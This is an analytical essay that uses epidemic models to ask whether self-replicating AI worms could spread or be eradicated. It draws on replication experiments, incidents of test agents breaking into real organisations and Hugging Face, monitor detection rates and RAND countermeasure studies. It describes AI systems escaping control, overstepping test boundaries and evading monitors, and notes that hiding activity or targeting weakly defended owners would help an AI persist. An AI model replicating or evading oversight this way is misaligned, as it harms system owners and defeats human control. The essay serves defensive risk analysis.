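The models were better at breaking into servers than at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but usually failed during installation. Success rates rose quickly between model generations, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4.

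An infection could not spread at the 81% rate for Opus 4.6, because the copies it made were Qwen models, which are much less skilled. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked further targets with different flaws, they succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. To replace itself before someone removes it, a copy has to attack about 17 such servers at a 6% success rate, or about three at 33%.

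In a separate run, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with one prompt and then left it alone. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still able to continue.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A chain of single targets doesn't show how an infection spreads when many copies are active at once. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, tested this on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and smart devices. They released a worm driven by a freely available 2025 model, let it run for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

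On average the worm took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average run reached about five. Only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. Most failures came from faulty code written by the model, but other copies kept retrying the machines where attempts had failed. Once the worm controlled a machine, it launched a copy 88% of the time. The researchers had written tools for this step after finding that the model often got it wrong, which may be why copying was a smaller obstacle here than at Palisade.

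Unlike an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks, this one worked out an attack for each machine it met. On three additional machines with flaws published after the model's training, it used public information about the flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw may not make a machine immune, since the worm can look for another. Guan and colleagues also note that surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines. Both points make the SIS model a better fit than SIR.

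The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. Each machine could reach all the others, so the contact network had no hubs. A real company network that limits which machines can connect would have far fewer links.

The computing power was also partly artificial. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models quickly. To run several trials at once, the team ran the worm's model on a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. The worm started copies on the five machines as usual but didn't have to install the model there. The team tested installation separately, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say a worm starting from one GPU might have spread more slowly.

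### Cheap household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a replicating AI would need such chips. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the hardware included Macs, a small Nvidia development board and a PC with a powerful graphics card, and the installed model had 8 billion parameters.

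They also bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, since none had enough memory to hold it alone. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, or about 34,000 a day. This shows that such devices can run a fairly capable model together, but the researchers split the model themselves, so it doesn't show that an AI could set this up.

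Zhou and Freeman tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only model with downloadable weights to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed much smaller models on them, which could not have continued the process reliably.

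Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at installing a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The basic SIS model does not capture this improvement because it assumes a constant infection rate.

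Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same pace, though they called this a rough estimate. Small models can already complete the whole process of copying themselves to ordinary GPU servers some of the time, as Palisade found with Qwen3.6-27B. Cheap devices are harder targets because they have little memory and unfamiliar hardware and software.

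### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's copying test was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines had an open port that required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the test showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar objections.

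Zhou and Freeman called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Some of Kurtzer's objections matter more than others for forecasting spread. The open port matters a great deal, because the success rate could be far lower on machines that require a login. The separate server does too, because if every copy depends on one machine, turning that machine off ends the infection. The explicit instruction to spread matters less, because a criminal could give the same instruction, though it does mean the test isn't evidence of whether an AI would choose to replicate. The objection that nobody had shown hacking applies only to Anthropic's test, since the models at Palisade and Toronto had to break into their targets, although they were easy targets.

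The size of the files also makes copying difficult. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take six hours, and someone might well notice. Between data centres with gigabit connections, it would take about seven minutes. The AI may not need to send the file at all. In some of Palisade's runs, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face on its own initiative, and such a download could look like ordinary traffic.

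### Hosts and stepping stones

A machine can host a copy only if it has enough memory for the model and can run it at a useful speed. The AI can use other machines it controls as stepping stones to reach more machines while the model runs on a host elsewhere. In the Toronto design, 28 of the 33 machines could serve only as stepping stones.

| Machine | Evidence from the tests | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
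| Server with one or two 80 GB GPUs | Ran models of 27 to 122 billion parameters, which sometimes copied themselves | Host |
| PC with a good graphics card | Ran an 8-billion-parameter model | Host for small models, which still make too many mistakes |
| Group of 15 TV boxes | Together ran a 26-billion-parameter model very slowly | Possibly a slow shared host |
| Single device with 4 GB of memory | Ran a 1-billion-parameter model | Stepping stone |
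| Server or PC without a GPU | Ran the Toronto worm's harness but not its model | Stepping stone |

In an experiment at home, Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controlled his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It followed his rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model like this is far from able to break into another machine.

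If computing power limits how fast a worm can attack, the worm has to keep capturing hosts with GPUs, not just stepping stones, for the infection to grow. In the Toronto network, a worm that chose targets at random would have to infect about seven machines to find one with a GPU, or nearly ten if it had only one attempt at installing the model on each. If only 1 machine in 100 had a suitable GPU, each host would need to support about 100 infections before someone cleaned it, just to replace itself. A worm that looked for GPU servers first would need fewer infections.

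The hosts are therefore hubs, though not in the contact network. They resemble Mozi's supernodes, except that losing them would also stop new infections, because a stepping stone can't plan an attack without a host. The Toronto worm switched to another host when one became overloaded or unavailable. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could steal access to commercial AI models and so need fewer hosts, but the companies providing the models could cut it off.

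If groups of cheap devices could act as hosts, there would be many more hosts. Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a botnet that at its peak controlled more than 2 million devices, mostly TV boxes and routers. 量子位 reports their estimate that 2 million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies at once. The devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Each group would also have to infect 15 more devices to create another group.

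### How quickly people would have to clean machines

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. Doubling every three days is a growth rate of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231 per day. If nobody removes any copies, and most vulnerable machines in a well-mixed population are still healthy, each infected machine infects about 0.23 others per day.

If people clean infected machines at a rate of μ per day, the growth rate becomes 0.231 − μ. The infection shrinks only if μ is greater than 0.231, which means the average infection lasts less than 1/0.231, or 4.3 days. Cleaning alone would have to halve the number of infected machines in less time than copying alone takes to double it. The limit is the same even if a new copy needs a day or two to set itself up before spreading, as long as a machine is equally likely to be cleaned at any time.

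| Doubling time without cleaning | Average infection must be shorter than | R₀ if the average infection lasts 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days | 6.9 |
| 3 days | 4.3 days | 2.3 |
| 7 days | 10.1 days | 0.99 |
| 14 days | 20.2 days | 0.5 |

Such a worm would be far slower than SQL Slammer, which doubled within seconds. It would take about two months to grow from one copy to a million machines if it doubled every three days. That leaves people time to respond, but the average in the table includes the machines that nobody looks after. Suppose owners clean 99% of infected machines after one day on average, and the other 1% take a year. The overall average is then 4.6 days, so the infection still grows.

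If a replicating AI with a doubling time of three days lasted as long on a device as the average Mozi infection, about two days, its R₀ would be 0.46 and it would die out. If it lasted nine days, like the longer Mozi infections, R₀ would be about 2.1.

In the Toronto runs, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Growth was at first linear rather than exponential, so it had no fixed doubling time. Over the seven days, the infected machines accumulated roughly 80 machine-days and produced about 20 new copies, or one copy per machine every four days. By this rough measure, people would have to clean machines within four days on average to stop the worm. The true limit for that network was probably shorter, because each copy spread faster at the start, when more machines were uninfected.

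For most real networks the limit should be longer. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, it would spread a tenth as fast and people would have about 40 days. But faster chips and more efficient models would shorten each attack. Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's slow pace to the hundreds of requests it made to its model for each target.

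Nobody has measured most of the other quantities needed to estimate R₀ outside a laboratory:

- the share of real machines that such an AI could break into, especially those with active defences
- how many of those machines could host a copy, and how many others each could reach
- how long people would take to notice and remove a copy
- how often a cleaned machine would be infected again
- whether copies would go on working as well after dozens of generations.

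The Toronto and Palisade experiments had no defenders, so they provide no information about removal. An accident in 2026 showed that AI models can break into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes security tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the test machines were online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. They broke into three organisations, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), and malware that one model uploaded ran on 15 systems before its removal. Those systems ran the malware, not the model, so the incident also provides little evidence about how long a copy of an AI would survive.

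## Whether a replicating AI could be driven extinct

The vanishing epidemic threshold suggests an argument that nobody could ever eradicate a replicating AI:

1. A cleaned machine can catch the infection again.
2. A few machines, the hubs, can infect vastly more others than the average machine can.
3. Defenders clean the hubs no faster than other machines.
4. The network is so large that its epidemic threshold is close to zero.
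5. Therefore no rate of cleaning that people could achieve would end the infection.

In the SIS model, no rate of cleaning could drive a replicating AI extinct if the network is infinite and scale-free with an exponent of 3 or less. The epidemic threshold on such a network is zero, and faster cleaning lowers the spreading rate but never to zero. On a finite network the threshold is above zero, so some rate of cleaning would always work. Whether people could achieve that rate depends on the threshold, on how fast the AI infects new machines, and on how closely a real replicating AI would match the model.

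### Whether cleaned machines stay vulnerable

Guan and colleagues write that patching the flaws an ordinary worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. But owners don't always patch in time. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 by exploiting a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

An AI that devises new attacks could return to a cleaned machine through a different weakness that the owner hasn't fixed. If owners fix the weakness that let the AI in each time they clean a machine, the AI will eventually run out of existing weaknesses, and after that it can spread only as fast as new ones appear.

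Suppose one new usable weakness appears on each machine per year, and an infection lasts four days on average. In the long run, each machine spends at most four days a year infected, so at most about 1% of machines have a copy at any one time. On a billion machines, that is still up to about ten million copies. An AI like this could be rare and long-lived even on a network without hubs.

It therefore matters a lot who finds the weaknesses first. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch them. They also warn that a worm able to exploit flaws within days of their publication could act faster than many organisations can patch. If owners delete the copy but leave the weakness unpatched, the SIS model applies unchanged.

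### Hubs and computing power

A replicating AI that can try any internet address, as the Slammer worm did, has a contact network without hubs. Its epidemic threshold is an R₀ of 1, however large the network. This undermines the argument that a vanishing threshold would protect the AI from extinction, but the AI could still be hard to eradicate, because an infection with an R₀ above 1 can persist without hubs.

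An AI might be unable to exploit a network's hubs. A worm like the Toronto one needs so much computing power for each attack that it would reach its computing limit long before it ran out of links. Each infected machine would then have a fixed number of attacks to divide among its neighbours, which is one of the conditions that restore an epidemic threshold.

But servers with a lot of computing power can act as another kind of hub. A server with 100 GPUs can run about 100 times as many attacks as a server with one, so the AI has a reason to look for large servers first. Take a network of 990 servers with one GPU and 10 servers with 100. If the AI picks targets at random, the average captured server has about 2 GPUs. If its chance of capturing a server is proportional to the server's number of GPUs, the average is about 51, and each infection leads to about 25 times as many new ones as it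 would with random targeting. This higher average equals the mean square of the GPU counts divided by their mean. The same ratio, calculated for links instead of GPUs, sets the epidemic threshold in the 2001 theory.

### Whether defenders clean the best hosts faster

In that example, the AI gains nothing from the large servers if their owners clean them 100 times as fast as other people clean their machines. This is plausible, since large computing providers have security teams and most owners of TV boxes do not.

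But a security team can still be slow. According to OpenAI's timeline of the attack on Hugging Face by agents it was testing, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July 2026. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July, 12 days after the agents got out. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June about agents taking the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. These agents weren't copying themselves to new machines. If they had been, and their number had doubled every three days, it would have grown 16-fold in those 12 days.

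OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor will alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

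A quick response helps only if the monitor detects the AI. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. If a monitor immediately removed half of an AI's copies and missed the rest, R₀ would only halve.

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct class of threat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active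 investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This is good evidence that an AI company could have eradicated a rogue AI from its own machines in early 2026. It is weaker evidence for December, because METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also doesn't extend to other people's machines, such as TV boxes, because the company can't disconnect them.

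### Thresholds on networks of realistic size

Suppose an infected machine passes a copy along any given link once every 100 days on average. Dividing the threshold by this rate gives the longest that infections can last on average with the AI still dying out. The table uses the 2001 formula for networks with an average degree of about 6.

| Network | Threshold | Average infection must be shorter than |
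|---|---|---|
| Six links per machine, any size | 0.167 | 17 days |
| γ = 3, a million machines | 0.048 | 4.8 days |
| γ = 3, a billion machines | 0.032 | 3.2 days |
| γ = 2.5, a million machines | 0.005 | 12 hours |
| γ = 2.5, a billion machines | 0.0005 | 72 minutes |
| γ = 2.5, any large size, at most 1,000 links per machine | 0.022 | 2.2 days |

With γ = 3, people would have about three days even on a network of a billion machines, a deadline that is hard to meet but not obviously impossible. If the links are fixed, the limit could be shorter, because a hub's neighbours can reinfect it. The eigenvalue formula gives 1.8 days for a million machines and about 8 hours for a billion. These are worst-case figures, because the true threshold may be higher.

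The claim that no achievable rate of cleaning would work is most plausible for a network of a billion machines with γ = 2.5. The largest hub in that network has about two million links, so at this infection rate it would have to infect 20,000 machines a day. A simple program that exploits one known flaw might do that, but none of the AI systems in the replication experiments came close.

An infection can persist for millions of years on just 100 fully linked machines if its spreading rate is twice the epidemic threshold. The number of machines therefore matters less than how quickly people clean them and how many others each one can infect.

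### Copies that return from outside

In the SIS model, an infection that reaches zero cannot return, but a replicating AI could return even after every running copy had been shut down. An owner might restore an infected backup, or someone might download the weights and release the AI again, by accident or on purpose. If the weights were public, removing them from Hugging Face would not delete the copies people had already saved.

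Backups are a particular problem because defenders rely on them to clean machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) studies dormant instructions hidden in AI agents rather than AI systems that copy themselves, but the difficulty is similar. Restoring an earlier state can bring the hidden instructions back, and an infected agent with permission to alter backups may already have damaged them.

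How much a return matters depends on R₀. When R₀ is below 1, each return causes an outbreak of 1/(1 − R₀) infections on average. If R₀ is 0.9 and the AI comes back once a month, it causes about 120 infections a year, which is a nuisance but not an epidemic. If defenders then relax and R₀ rises to 1.5, each return has a one in three chance of starting a lasting epidemic, and six returns have a 91% chance of starting at least one.

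Defenders have to keep R₀ below 1 even after no running copies remain, for as long as anyone might release a working copy.

### Adaptation on both sides

The model's infection and recovery rates are constant, but an AI and its opponents would both try to change them. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide its activity. An AI that hid well would last longer on each machine, and doubling the average length of an infection doubles R₀. To stay hidden, it would have to attack less often, because attacks attract attention. But if attacking half as often made each copy last three times as long, R₀ would still rise by half.

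An AI with money could also rent servers. Patches wouldn't prevent this, and a provider has no obvious reason to remove a customer who pays. The AI's growth would then depend on its income. If each copy earned 10% more than its rent, ten copies could pay for an eleventh. But renting leaves records. A provider that traced one copy might find others through the same account or source of payment, and shut them all down at once.

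Some defensive tools cut off what an AI needs, so defenders don't have to find every copy of its files. According to Axios, MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. This helps a company control its own agents but would do little to stop a copy on someone else's computer.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed a more ambitious measure, AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. These could stop an AI on a server even if the server's owner hadn't noticed it. But the issuer would have to know which chips were running a copy of the AI, since an infected server would normally belong to a legitimate user. The think tank also says that existing versions need hardening against attack, and that countries would have to coordinate to ensure every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

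### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It covers only measures that the US might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. In epidemic terms, these measures would remove machines from the network, stop transmission or speed up cleaning.

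The US could try to remove machines by detonating nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would disable, because ordinary buildings weaken them and data centres may weaken them a lot. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

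The US could try to stop transmission by shutting down the internet, but the internet has no central switch. One possible target is the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the US. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

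Vermeer points out that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. If the shutdown stopped all transmission and people removed copies after ten days on average, a million infected machines would take about 144 days to clear. Reconnecting sooner could let the remaining copies spread again. Cleaning would probably be slower than usual because people would have to organise it without the internet.

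To speed up cleaning, defenders could release an AI that searched for copies and deleted them. Vermeer also discusses "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. Defenders would have an important advantage because they could dedicate whole data centres to the task, while the rogue AI would rely on captured machines. But the restrictions needed to keep a hunting AI under control might make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

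Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work, and stresses prevention and advance planning. The study does not show that eradication is impossible. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, and Vermeer says that more options would be available if countries had coordinated beforehand. RAND has also rehearsed a US response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

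Opinions differ on how worrying self-replicating AI is. Air and colleagues emphasise that defenders can't contain a self-spreading agent at a single point and must disable every copy. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts don't see the Toronto worm as a reason to panic. Bonifacic (2026) argues in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat is less new than it seems.

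AI companies have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger a particular level of stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Neither change is evidence about whether people could eradicate a replicating AI that had already spread.

### A slow replicator on household devices

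If an AI ran on groups of 15 cheap TV boxes, at the 34,000 tokens a day that Zhou and Freeman measured, owners would rarely patch the boxes, so cleaned ones would stay vulnerable. The AI could scan for targets, so its epidemic threshold would be an R₀ of 1.

Suppose each attack takes 300 requests to the model, with 1,000 tokens of output each. A group of 15 devices would need about nine days per attack. At the Toronto worm's success rate of 44%, the group would capture a new device about every 20 days. If each device stayed infected for nine days on average, like the longer Mozi infections, the group would lose one about every 14 hours. It would have to work about 34 times as fast to replace its losses. At today's speeds, such an AI would die out even if no one tried to eradicate it.

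The AI does not have to reason about every target. It could use an ordinary worm to infect devices, then run its model on them. Eradicating the AI from those devices would be about as hard as eradicating the worm.

If the roughly 12,500 devices that Mozi infected on an average day in 2025 had as much memory as the TV boxes, they could form about 830 groups and produce a combined 325 tokens a second. Each group would still lose a device every 14 hours, so the AI would constantly have to move parts of the model to replacements. Defenders might never clear all the devices, but they would have a good chance of stopping the model from running on them.

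### A large model in data centres

A large model needs far fewer but much better machines. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. These GPUs are expensive and use a lot of power, so they are easier to find than a TV box.

Suppose that 100,000 installations worldwide could run the model, and that large providers own 90% of them. If no other installation had a copy yet, each copy would make another every four days, roughly the average pace in the Toronto experiment. Smaller owners take 30 days on average to remove a copy. The table shows how R₀ depends on the large providers' response and on the AI's choice of targets.

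| Large providers remove copies after | Targets | R₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Random | 0.98 |
| 12 days | Random | 3.5 |
| 1 day | Smaller owners only | 7.5 |

If the large providers respond within a day, the AI slowly dies out. If they take 12 days, as OpenAI did in July, it spreads. If the AI learns to avoid the large providers, their speed makes no difference. With an R₀ of 7.5, it would eventually occupy about 87% of the smaller owners' 10,000 installations, provided that cleaned ones stayed vulnerable. It would then persist indefinitely, even though the contact network has no hubs and most of the world's suitable equipment is well defended.

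To eradicate the AI, the smaller owners would have to remove copies within four days on average, or fix enough weaknesses to have the same effect on its spread. The large providers could help by sharing what they learned from attacks on their own machines, but only if the smaller owners acted on it.

Household devices and data centres could also together sustain an infection that neither could sustain alone. Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of AI agents. The infection would die out within either class alone, but it grows by a factor of 1.092 per generation because it also passes between them. Limiting outside connections and what can persist in the agents reduces the factor to 0.381, so a thousand infections would shrink to about one after seven generations.

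A replicating AI could also persist by spreading between two kinds of machine, even if it would die out within each kind alone. Suppose that each infected household device infects an average of 0.5 other household devices, and each infected data-centre server infects an average of 0.5 other servers. Without infections between the two groups, the AI would soon disappear from both. But if each server also captures ten household devices, and one device in 20 gives the AI a way into another server, the combined growth factor is 0.5 + √(10 × 0.05), or about 1.2. Because this is above 1, the AI would spread. Defenders who counted only infections between servers would wrongly conclude that it was dying out.
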